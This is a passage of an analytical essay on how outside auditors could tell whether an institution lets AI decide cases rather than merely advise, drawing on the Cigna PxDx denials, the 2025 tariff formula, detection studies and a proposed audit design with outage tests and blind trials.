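Anyone who follows up a flag has to be ready for an innocent explanation. In chess, Regan's quick screening can lead to a full test, which takes hours of computing per game. The full test most often shows that the player faced positions in which the best move was easier to find than usual. In 2026, the machine learning conference ICLR used software to look for invented references in papers. Because the software had a significant false-positive rate, at least three people looked at each flagged paper before the organizers rejected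 any.

A public accusation needs much more. In July 2026 the ethics commission of FIDE, the International Chess Federation, banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, over public statements about other players, including David Navara and the late Daniel Naroditsky. The commission objected that he had publicly linked identifiable players with cheating without sufficient verification. It did not rule on whether his statistics were sound, because it lacked a full description of his method. *Chess federation suspends former world champion* (Brown, 2026) reports that Kramnik said he would appeal.

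Regan thinks the required confidence should depend on how serious the consequences are. For sanctions against chess players, he interprets the Court of Arbitration for Sport's standard as 99% to 99.9% confidence, and prefers 99.5%, or one wrong decision in 200. A somewhat lower standard might be fair for a public agency, because it has less claim to privacy than a chess player and citizens have a stronger interest in how it makes decisions.

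For 99.5% of accusations to be correct at a base rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 60%, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 6,300. The two independent signals described above would have a rate of about 1 in 1,100, which is far too high. Confirming a rate of 1 in 6,300 by experiment would require testing around 19,000 non-delegating agencies without a single wrong flag, which is more than most countries have. An accuser who wants that much certainty would need a test whose design determines its error rate, as at ICML, or evidence from inside the institution.

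## Did the AI decide, or did it only advise?

Someone can correctly accuse an institution of using AI and still be wrong about what the AI does. To show that the AI made a decision, an outsider has to establish both that no person weighed the individual case and that an AI system settled it. Most evidence bears on only one of these. For example, a very short handling time may show that nobody read the file, but it doesn't show what decided the claim.

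### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known evidence about review time comes from Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on the company's internal records from 2022. Over two months, Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at that average speed. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said, adding that a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

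An average can hide a few careful reviews. Clicking through 50 claims in ten seconds takes 0.2 seconds per claim, so a doctor who did that with 99 claims could spend 100 seconds on the next one and still average 1.2. But the average does limit how many claims can have received a real review:

share reviewed ≤ average time per case / shortest time a real review takes

If a real review takes at least a minute, Cigna's doctors could have reviewed at most 2% of these claims, or 0.4% if it takes at least five minutes.

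Outsiders can calculate such a limit without timing anyone if they know how many decisions an institution makes and how many people make them. The benefits office in the earlier example has about six minutes of staff time for each decision. If properly weighing a housing claim takes at least half an hour, at most a fifth of the claims got that much attention. Cigna's denial letters carried a doctor's signature. Anyone who had collected all the letters signed by the busiest doctor could have calculated that the doctor had about ten seconds per claim, even working full-time on nothing else.

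Simple arithmetic can sometimes rule out human judgment in most of an institution's decisions without any access to its internal workings, which partly answers the skeptics. But each patient saw only one letter, and ProPublica got the totals from a company spreadsheet.

An observer also can't tell from the timing what kind of system was used. According to ProPublica, more than a decade ago a Cigna team led by Alan Muney drew up a list of the tests and procedures that the company would accept for particular illnesses. If a claim's procedure did not match its diagnosis, the system turned it down and sent it to a doctor, who signed the denials in batches. Nothing in the account suggests that the system learned from data. The doctors seem to have been approving the output of a written rule, but they could have approved a learned model's output just as fast.

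The list did not always replace a doctor's judgment. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the patient's file, since reviewing cheap claims often cost more than paying them. The company estimated that adding the test to the list would lead it to reject more than 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million. No doctor had been deciding these claims, but an outsider who noticed the sudden refusals might have concluded that software had taken over from doctors. A better clue would have been that Cigna now paid for the test with some diagnoses and refused it with others, as a written rule would require.

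#### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. The company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary, but denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

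This dispute is partly about what counts as a review. A doctor who compares two codes with a policy has checked everything the rule depends on, and could do so quickly, though hardly in 1.2 seconds. But the doctor has not considered anything about the patient that the codes leave out.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions, as its health plans promised, because the doctors used the system. The judge rejected this reading of the plans in March 2025. Under that reading, an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to the ruling quoted in Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The ruling let part of the case continue, but it did not establish how Cigna's doctors worked, because a court generally assumes at that stage that the plaintiffs' allegations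 are true.

*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) also contains a rare check on outsiders' guesses. Six patients said that PxDx had processed their claims. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter listing the codes and the policy, and that no such letter existed for three of the six. The patients offered no evidence to the contrary, so the court relied on Cigna's account of its own records and found that PxDx had not processed those three patients' claims.

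One of the three was a woman whose insurer refused to pay for an ultrasound that its published policy seemed to cover. Her suspicion was reasonable. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a similar suspicion when Cigna refused to pay for a blood test. The letter was so vague that he doubted anyone had taken much care, and ProPublica found that his claim had gone through PxDx. Both patients received questionable refusals on medical grounds, and only internal records could show which refusal came from the system.

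By August 2026, two of the six patients were still suing, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that removed another patient from the case that month. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and a similar lawsuit was under way in Connecticut. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that the patients apply by October 29 to represent everyone in their position, with Cigna's response due in January 2027. Neither court had decided whether the doctors really reviewed the claims.

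### When reviewers almost always agree

Suppose a benefits office reveals that its caseworkers accept 98% of an AI system's recommendations. This might mean that they approve whatever appears on the screen. It might also mean that the system is good and that careful caseworkers usually reach the same conclusion. If staff override only wrong recommendations, then

override rate = share of recommendations that are wrong × share of wrong ones that staff catch

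An override rate of 2% could come from a system that is wrong 2.2% of the time and staff who catch about nine errors in ten. It could equally come from a system that is wrong 20% of the time and staff who catch one in ten. Here are two invented offices:

| | Careful office | Rubber-stamping office |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Plainly wrong recommendations | 22 | 200 |
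| Plainly wrong recommendations that staff approved | 2 | 180 |
| Typical time on an easy claim | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Typical time on a hard claim | 25 minutes | 1 minute |

The offices differ in how staff respond when the system is plainly wrong, such as when it refuses a claim for lack of a document that is in the file. A few such cases can be strong evidence. If a careful caseworker would miss such an error 10% of the time and a rubber-stamping one would always miss it, each approved error multiplies the odds of rubber-stamping by ten. Three would multiply the odds by 1,000 if the mistakes were independent, but they may not be, because a confusing screen could lead a careful person to make the same mistake three times. Even many approvals of correct recommendations do much less to distinguish the two offices.

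The time reviewers spend on hard cases is useful evidence for a similar reason. People who weigh claims slow down when the facts are complicated, so the difference in review time between easy and hard claims matters more than the average. But outsiders rarely know review times, and even a long one shows only that a person could have weighed the case, since a caseworker may study a file for 25 minutes and still defer to the computer.

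#### What appeals can show

Outsiders rarely have records of overrides, but they may be able to find out how often appeals succeed. Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers pointed out in a letter to Cigna, described by ProPublica, that about 80% of one group of appealed denials were overturned. These were refusals to approve treatment in advance, not PxDx denials. A rate that high suggests that the first reviewers let many errors through, although patients who appealed probably had unusually strong cases.

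Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If 80% of those appeals succeeded, they would expose errors in 4% of all denials, but no one would review the 95% that patients didn't appeal.

Van Terheyden's appeal also shows that a bad reason for a refusal doesn't reliably indicate that a machine made the decision. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal to pay for his vitamin D test because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the test was meant to detect one. An outside doctor later decided that the test was justified, and Cigna paid.

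#### Staff cuts

Institutions that lose staff have a strong reason to give up human review. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cutbacks: "We just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas was talking about AI agents in IT work, and he wanted them to have minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. His remark is not evidence that the department lets AI decide anyone's benefits.

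Comparing staffing with output may help outsiders judge whether staff had time to review each case. If a benefits office went from ten caseworkers to four and still issued 4,000 decisions a week, the average caseworker time per decision would fall from 6 minutes to 2.4. At most 8% of claims could then get a half-hour review, down from 20%. These figures would not show whether AI was doing the work of the caseworkers who left.

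### Recognizing an AI's choices

Evidence about time and agreement can at best show that no person weighed the cases. To show that an AI decided them, outsiders need something distinctive in the decisions, and people are poor at spotting it. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, gave people and an early-2023 version of ChatGPT the same instructions for making decisions in five economic games. They then showed 647 other people pairs of decisions, one from a person and one from ChatGPT, and paid them a bonus for identifying ChatGPT's.

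The raters did better than guessing in only one game, the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 5 points if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 8 and the other gets 1. ChatGPT always cooperated, while people sometimes defected.

Even a perfect rater could not have done very well. In the main experiment, 57% of people cooperated when they knew their partner was human. If the raters saw decisions with the same split, 43% of pairs contained a defector, who had to be the person. In the other 57%, both players cooperated, so the rater could only guess. The best possible score would be 43% + 57%/2, or about 72%. Seeing more decisions from each player would help, but some people might cooperate every time.

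In another game, two players each named one of five planets and earned more if they named the same one. Here the raters did worse than chance, mistaking ChatGPT's choices for human ones.

The raters did much better when they could also read a short written justification for each decision. ChatGPT's explanations tended to be technical and to mention expected payoffs, so the raters beat guessing in every game except the one with the planets. Current models write differently, so this clue may no longer work. An AI can also write the reasons for a decision a person made, so an explanation that is recognizably AI-written is weaker evidence of who decided.

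The experiment also gives a small reason to expect hidden delegation. Participants let ChatGPT decide 42% of the time when the other player would not find out, and 38% when the other player would.

### Detecting help from the steps people take

A computer may find patterns that people miss, especially if it has a record of how someone reached a decision. *How to Detect (Unauthorized) AI Assistance in Tactical Decision-Making* (Gurney and King, 2025) describes a test at the University of Southern California that used an abstract task. Participants turned digital dials to find the highest value in a simulated landscape, some alone and some with advice from an AI. The researchers converted each participant's search into images and trained neural networks to tell the two groups apart.

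The best networks were right more than 86% of the time, without any information about how the AI worked. People working alone tended to make small, cautious changes and to return to places they had already tried. Those with AI help searched in a more regular way and used what they found sooner. The help was easier to detect in landscapes with many peaks, because in simple ones people and AI used much the same strategy.

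This is the best evidence here that AI involvement can leave a recognizable pattern in choices as well as in words. But it counts against treating such a pattern as proof of delegation, since participants in the assisted group still made the choices themselves. The study compared people with and without advice, and did not test for differences between an AI that advised and one that decided.

Gurney and King's method also needs the whole search, and they note that the final result may contain no direct trace of the AI. The method therefore cannot be used on a single refusal letter. Outsiders see the steps in only a few settings, such as when a seller changes a price several times or a benefits office requests one document after another.

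### The tariff formula

In April 2025 many people thought the content of one decision showed that a government had used AI. President Trump had announced separate tariff rates for a long list of countries, and the rates followed a simple formula. It divides the US trade deficit with a country by US imports from that country, then halves the result, with a minimum of 10%. If the United States imports $100 billion of goods from a country and sells it $40 billion, the deficit is $60 billion and the tariff is 30%. The official version also contained two Greek letters, but Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) explains that the White House had set them at 4 and 0.25, which multiply to 1 and so don't affect the result.

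Social media users then found that the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok suggested much the same formula when asked for an "easy" way to fix trade deficits, according to a report in The Verge quoted by Fortune (2025). The economist Wojtek Kopczuk, who edits the *Journal of Public Economics*, posted "Confirmed, ChatGPT".

The match is stronger evidence of AI involvement when people would rarely have come up with the same formula themselves. Suppose a chatbot would suggest the formula 80% of the time. If officials looking for a simple rule would choose it 40% of the time without AI, the match only doubles the odds that a chatbot was involved. If they would choose it 1% of the time, the match multiplies the odds by 80.

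The lower figure has some support. A Washington Post reporter, quoted in Newsquawk's *US President Trump reportedly personally selected the formula for determining country-specific tariffs*, could not confirm who wrote the formula but noted its striking similarity to methods that Trump's adviser Peter Navarro had backed in public. Navarro was also the loudest supporter of aggressive tariffs in the White House discussions, according to the Star Tribune's *Inside President Trump’s whirlwind decision to blow up global trade*. Oren Ziv, an economist at Michigan State University, told ABC News (2025) that 99% of trade economists had never seen such a formula, but the people choosing the tariffs were mostly not trade economists.

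The chatbot tests were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The people who ran them already knew the answer they were looking for. One widely shared ChatGPT prompt, reproduced in Futurism's *Trump Tariffs Show Signs of Being Written by AI*, specified a minimum of 10%, which was part of the White House's plan. The four chatbots' answers weren't independent either, since the chatbots learned from much of the same text. They may have agreed because this is the obvious answer for anyone who wants a quick rule based on trade deficits, in which case people would often reach it too.

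A match on an unusual detail would have been more convincing. According to another article in Fortune (2025), two economists at a conservative think tank found that the White House had used the wrong value for one of the formula's variables. If several chatbots had made the same mistake without prompting, coincidence would have been much less plausible. The same problem applies to the hedge funds whose trades resembled ChatGPT's answers, because a skilled manager could have made those trades without ChatGPT.

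Even a proven link to a chatbot would not have shown that the chatbot made the decision. The Post's sources said that Trump personally picked the formula from several options, some of them more sophisticated. If a chatbot wrote that option, it only advised Trump, who made the choice. The formula then set almost every country's rate mechanically, and the rates would have been the same whether a chatbot or an aide had suggested the formula.

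## How an outside audit could be built from these methods

No regulator, newspaper or research group appears to have an established procedure for this kind of audit. The design below is based on the evidence and applied to the benefits office from the first example, which suddenly sped up one March but still promises on its website that trained caseworkers decide every claim.

### Stating the claim and collecting the letters

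The auditors begin by writing down the claim they want to test. "The office uses AI" is too vague, because it would be true even if a caseworker only used a chatbot to fix spelling. A better claim is that, since March, an AI system has decided most refusals of housing support without any person weighing the case. Proof that nobody weighed the cases would by itself contradict the website, so the auditors could have a finding worth publishing even if they never learned what software the office had bought.

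Next they collect every published letter, though these may not be typical of all decisions. *P2NIA* (2025), a paper on auditing algorithms, shows that outside auditors get a biased estimate of how an institution's system behaves when they lack the real distribution of its data. If the office published only contested decisions, refusals would be more common in the letters than among all decisions. Comparing the number of letters each month with the office's own statistics would show how many are missing.

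The auditors should also keep a dated copy with a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An AI trading company has done something similar with its own records. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) published a fingerprinted log of 2,627 trades by the company's four AI agents, along with nine tests that anyone can rerun. For each trade, the agent declared a price at which it would cut its losses, so readers can check whether it did. The company was assessing its own product and most of the trades were simulated, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

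The outage test requires the time of each decision, but the office's letters give only the date. Claimants with online accounts get a notification when the office decides, and volunteers could forward theirs to supply the time.

### Fixing the markers and thresholds

Before analyzing the letters, the auditors choose their markers. These might be the median wait, the share of letters dated on weekends, and the share of refusals that share a run of twenty words with another refusal. For each marker, they write down how large a change counts and over what period, and they also set how many markers must agree. They then deposit this plan with someone who has no stake in the result. Such choices can change the result considerably. In the study of German petrol stations, the team labeled 30% of stations as adopters, but 20% after changing its markers and time window.

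Speed, Sunday letters and repeated sentences made people suspicious, so an audit that chooses them as markers for that reason is bound to find them odd. They can justify starting the audit, but it should rely mostly on behavior that nobody had examined when the suspicion arose, such as what the office does during an outage.

The auditors set the thresholds using offices known not to delegate decisions to AI. Suppose inspectors have recently confirmed that caseworkers decide the claims at 100 similar offices. The auditors compute the same markers for those offices and choose thresholds at which the whole test would flag very few of them. If they can't find enough such offices, they can use the benefits office's own letters from, say, 2015 to 2019, which no current language model could have written. Old letters are a weaker standard because rule-based programs and some learned models were already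 in use then, and the benefit rules may have changed since. This step estimates the false-positive rate but provides no evidence about whether the benefits office itself delegates decisions.

The auditors wait until this point to look for structural breaks. If several markers shift within a month of each other, and only two of the 100 comparison offices show anything similar over three years, the auditors can say that around March the office changed how it handles claims. If the comparison offices also sped up that month, a new law is a more likely explanation than new software.

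After recording the date of the break, the auditors can search public purchasing records. A software contract that started in February would be good supporting evidence because the auditors chose the date without using it, but it wouldn't show what the software did.

### Comparing the letters with a model's answers

The auditors can give the facts in each letter to several current AI models and ask whether they would grant the claim. A high rate of agreement can mean little, as a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows. A judge there decided whether to release people after an arrest or require cash bail. A risk-assessment tool made a recommendation in all 1,891 cases, and the judge saw it in a random half of them. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyzed the results in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

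The judge agreed with the tool in 75.5% of cases when its recommendation was visible and 69.9% when it was not. Even if the judge and the tool had decided independently, they would have agreed about 57% of the time, because both usually favored release. So agreement of 70% or more between the benefits office and an AI model would not by itself be evidence that the office was using the model.

A rise in agreement after March, with no similar rise at the comparison offices, would be more informative. The difference in Wisconsin was 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0, from fewer than 1,000 cases in each group. The benefits office makes that many decisions in two days, so the auditors could detect a much smaller change. But the Wisconsin judge was free to ignore the tool and often did, so advice alone can produce a rise of this size.

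The auditors should not expect a perfect match even if an AI does make the decisions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, describes an experiment that reran AI agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times. The most capable models repeated their earlier result in only 50% to 96% of cases. Suppliers also update their models without notice, so a model the auditors question in December may differ from the one the office used in March. The auditors should ask each question several times, record the model version and keep the answers.

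The most useful letters are those about claims that AI models and caseworkers usually decide differently. Suppose current models tend to count a student grant as income and the comparison offices don't. If the benefits office started counting grants in March, that would be stronger evidence of AI use than agreement with the models on many obvious claims, although a new manager could also have reinterpreted the rule. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the facts of their bail cases to Llama 3, an AI model from 2024, and its decisions required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's did. Auditors could look for a similar consistent tendency, but they would have to measure it in the models available when the office made its decisions.

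### Watching the office during outages

Wu's public registry of AI outages makes the next step practical. It lists 175 disruptions at OpenAI between January 2025 and October 2026 that affected software developers and lasted from one hour to a day, totaling 887 hours. It lists 303 at Anthropic, totaling 838 hours. If OpenAI's disruptions were spread evenly over the week, an office open 40 hours a week would have been open during about ten hours of them a month.

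For each outage, the auditors count the office's decisions and compare the total with totals for the same hours on nearby days and on the same weekday in earlier weeks. Wu's study drops any comparison period that overlaps another outage and requires at least two to remain. Chong found that trading volume fell markedly only about 30 minutes into ChatGPT outages, so the auditors should also decide in advance whether to skip the start of each outage.

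Suppose the outages total ten hours and the office slows down by 20%. If decisions arrive independently, the standard deviation of their count is roughly the square root of the expected count.

| Decisions the auditors can see per hour | Expected in 10 hours | Observed | Standard deviation | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 45 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 800 | 32 | 6.3 |
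| 5 | 50 | 40 | 7 | 1.4 |

Chance would almost never produce the shortfalls in the first two rows. In the last row, an office that had not slowed down would still make 40 or fewer decisions about 9% of the time.

The benefits office makes about 100 decisions an hour, but which row of the table applies depends on how many the auditors can see with a time attached. If only one claimant in twenty forwards a notification, the auditors see five an hour, and the last row applies. They would then need about 45 hours of outages, which would take four to five months to accumulate, for a 20% slowdown to reach three standard deviations.

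Real counts also vary more than this model assumes, because caseworkers fall ill, computers fail, and claims arrive in waves. Suppose these typically move the office's output by 10% in either direction during any one outage. The table below shows the shortfall, in standard deviations, for the same 20% slowdown.

| Decisions per hour | Simple model | One ten-hour outage | Five separate two-hour outages |
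|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Doubling the number of decisions barely helps once the office's ordinary ups and downs dominate, but spreading the same ten hours over several outages helps a lot. Instead of guessing at the 10%, the auditors can pick hundreds of random periods with no outage and see how often output falls by a fifth anyway.

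A 20% slowdown is large compared with what researchers have found in markets. Retail trading volume fell by only 5.6% during the ChatGPT outages that Xiaoxue He (2026) analyzed in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*. A fall of that size at the benefits office would be 56 decisions out of 1,000, which could be due to chance even under the simple model. An office that used one AI service to decide every claim and had no backup should slow down by far more than 20%.

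A clear slowdown would show that the office depends on the service. It would not show that the AI decides claims, because caseworkers who rely on it to write letters would also have to wait. The 800 letters that still go out can help with this. If the office normally refuses 30% of claims, chance alone would move the share among 800 letters by about 1.6 percentage points, so a drop to 24% would stand out. An AI that only typed letters would not change who gets refused. (Caseworkers might deal with the easiest claims first during an outage, so the auditors should compare similar claims.)

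The lack of a slowdown would not prove that the office works without AI. It might run its own model, or its caseworkers might have absorbed the AI's methods. Wu cites research in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept up their faster pace when it went down. A short test can also measure the wrong thing. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes an earlier study of Italy's temporary ChatGPT ban, which found no significant overall change in the amount or quality of Italian programmers' work on the code-sharing site GitHub. They did, however, close noticeably fewer issues, which are reports of bugs and other tasks.

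### Asking for the records

By this point the auditors may have found that the office changed its procedure in March, that its decisions have moved closer to those of current AI models, and that it slows down when an AI service fails. Together these findings would make heavy AI use very likely. The auditors need the office's records to find out whether caseworkers still weigh the claims.

A general request for information will probably get a general answer. Canada's immigration department uses an algorithm to sort visitor visa applications. According to the department's official assessment of the system, officers issue all refusals and make the final decision on every application. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) finds that the assessment gives little detail about what information the algorithm uses, how it sorts applications by complexity, or how the sorting affects the outcome. A separate expert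 review mainly examined how the department built the model, not how officers made decisions. An applicant who read both documents would still not know how much attention an officer gives to a file the algorithm marked as difficult.

The auditors should instead choose 200 refusals at random and ask for the complete history of each. Ren and colleagues list five things a reviewer needs in order to reconstruct an AI trading agent's decision, and they carry over to the benefits office with little change:

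- the information the AI had, with the time it arrived;
- the reasons the AI gave;
- the link between the action and the intention and permission behind it;
- the version and settings of the model;
- anything a person did to approve, change or stop the decision.

None of the surveyed studies recorded all five, so gaps in the office's files would not prove concealment. The request should also go out early, because the EU AI Act's logging rules, where they apply, require institutions to keep the logs of high-risk systems for only six months.

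Ren and colleagues trust an AI agent's own explanation least, internal logs more, and outside confirmation, such as a broker's records, most. For the benefits office, outside confirmation might be the AI supplier's bills. If the supplier charged for 4,000 assessments in a week when the office made 4,000 decisions, the office could hardly maintain that it used AI only for difficult claims.

Even complete logs may show only that caseworkers nearly always agreed with the AI. A regulator could then repeat the Wisconsin experiment by having the office hide the AI's recommendation in a random half of new claims. If caseworkers reach the AI's answer 98% of the time when they can see it and 75% when they can't, seeing it changes the outcome of at least 23% of claims, compared with about 6% in Wisconsin. An effect that large would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping if the reviewers found the AI's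 recommendations no better than the caseworkers' own decisions. If the recommendations were better, careful caseworkers might have changed their minds because the advice was good.

### Who could run it, and the right of reply

Journalists, campaigners and university researchers could do everything up to the request for records. After that they would need the office's cooperation, a freedom-of-information law or a lawsuit. A regulator or a national audit office could carry out the whole procedure. In banking, the regulator's powers would depend on the country. Ren and colleagues note that the UK's principles for managing the risks of models cover AI that informs business decisions, while the US guidance issued in April 2026 excludes generative AI and AI agents.

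The people who suspect the office can propose the claim, but someone who doesn't know which office is under suspicion should do the calculations. The auditors may need AI to read tens of thousands of letters. The safeguards Ren and colleagues propose for AI that audits trading agents would also suit this case. The auditing AI should be unable to change the records, should come from a different model family than the one under review, and should leave the final judgment to a person.

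The office must have a chance to reply before anyone publishes its name. The auditors should send it the data, markers, thresholds and calculations, and allow perhaps four weeks. An innocent office may be able to explain all the findings with, for example, a contract for temporary staff and a new letter template. If the office answers only that "caseworkers make the final decision", it has repeated the claim the audit is testing. The auditors should choose which case files the office produces, because the office would choose the ones its staff had handled carefully.

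The office may object that disclosure would expose a trade secret or help people cheat. The sensitive details need not reach the public, as in the arrangement Cofone and Strandburg propose. An independent reviewer could inspect the case files and report only how many of the 200 refusals a caseworker had really considered.

Auditors should publish only what the evidence supports and include the office's reply. For example, they can defend the statement "Output fell by a fifth during five AI outages, and the office declined to explain why," but they would need the case files to support the claim "AI decides your benefits."

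### How long the signals would last

The best evidence on how long a detection model keeps working comes from the Paris stock exchange. Ibikunle and colleagues trained a model on data from 2009, and it predicted high-frequency trading as well in 2017 as in 2010, though it was always poor at tracking changes within a single stock. The team argues that high-frequency traders' main strategies have remained stable even as the technology changed. These traders still have to be fast, so their speed still shows in trading data. The high-frequency labels in the Paris data end in 2017, so researchers can't use them to check whether the model would work today.

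A benefits office has no such need to behave in one particular way, so the signs of AI use there will probably fade faster. Favorite phrases are likely to disappear first, since a new model may not use them. Caseworkers who have read thousands of AI drafts may also start to write like them, so an office that has stopped using AI could still appear to use it. Agreement with a particular model also stops being useful evidence when the supplier replaces that model.

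An institution that knows the markers can alter them too. How long a marker stays useful will depend on how hard it is to change. Rewording a letter is easy. But an office that bought AI in order to employ fewer caseworkers can't restore a believable number of decisions per person without giving up the savings or falsifying its staffing figures. The ratio of decisions to staff may therefore stay useful longer than any feature of the letters, though it can show only that people lacked the time to weigh each case.

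Other people can't check an audit if its markers are secret, but institutions can use published markers to see what to change. The auditors can partly solve this by keeping the deposited plan private until they finish, then publishing it in full. They should expect the markers to work less well next time, and should measure the false-positive rate again before each new audit.

### The missing trial

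Nobody knows how often this audit would be right. Finding out would take a blind trial on institutions whose use of AI is known to a third party but not to the auditors.

A small precedent from financial markets is Challenge Data's *Market surveillance*, a contest in which participants sort traders into high-frequency, non-high-frequency and mixed groups. Their answers are compared with a classification by experts at the French markets regulator. A trial on benefits offices would also need a mixed group, because the hardest question is whether outsiders can tell an AI that decides from one that advises.

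Suppose a national audit office inspects 120 benefits offices and finds 40 that delegate decisions to AI, 40 where AI advises caseworkers who actually weigh the claims, and 40 that use no AI. It gives the auditors only information an outsider could collect, with the names removed because they could give the auditors clues. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, AI monitors looking for misconduct in a simulated market did noticeably worse once the researchers removed names that revealed each trader's role. The auditors submit a verdict on every office before the audit office reveals the answers.

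Suppose auditors flag 30 of the offices that delegate decisions to AI, 24 of the offices where AI only advises, and one of the offices without AI. They would have shown that they can detect AI use, but hardly that they can detect delegation. If they had tested only offices with full delegation and offices with no AI, they would have missed this problem and their results would have looked excellent.

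The trial could also include planted tests, with the offices' consent, and a final round in which the auditors see the case files. The results would be relevant to all four views.

| View | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior is enough | Auditors flag most delegating offices and very few advised ones | Auditors can't tell delegating offices from advised ones |
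| Behavior shows only how common AI use is | The estimated share of offices using AI is close to the true two-thirds, but many individual verdicts are wrong | Individual verdicts are reliable, or the estimated share is badly wrong |
| Outsiders must plant a test | Planted tests catch delegating offices that observation misses, and rarely flag the others | Most delegating offices pass the planted tests, or advised offices fail just as often |
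| Only records can settle it | Verdicts become accurate only after auditors see the case files | Verdicts are already accurate without the files |

Even if the auditors wrongly flagged none of the 80 offices that don't delegate, the true false-positive rate could be almost 4%. That would be low enough for choosing which offices to inspect, but far too high for accusing one in public.

Cheaper trials could come first. Wilinski and colleagues tested their methods in a simulated market where they knew every trader's type, and researchers could do much the same with old, anonymized claims. Some caseworkers would decide claims alone, others would decide them with AI advice, and an AI would decide the rest. For trading records, Ren and colleagues suggest inserting known faults, then counting how many affected decisions a reviewer finds and how many unaffected ones the reviewer wrongly flags. For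 the benefits office, researchers could take letters from an office without AI, replace a known share of the decisions with an AI's from a chosen date onward, and see whether the auditors find the date.

These exercises would leave out the institutions that matter most, because an institution that hides its use of AI will not volunteer. The full trial would need a regulator or audit office that can inspect institutions without their consent. That body would also have to keep the results confidential, because once the first institutions were exposed, all the others would have a reason to prepare for inspection.
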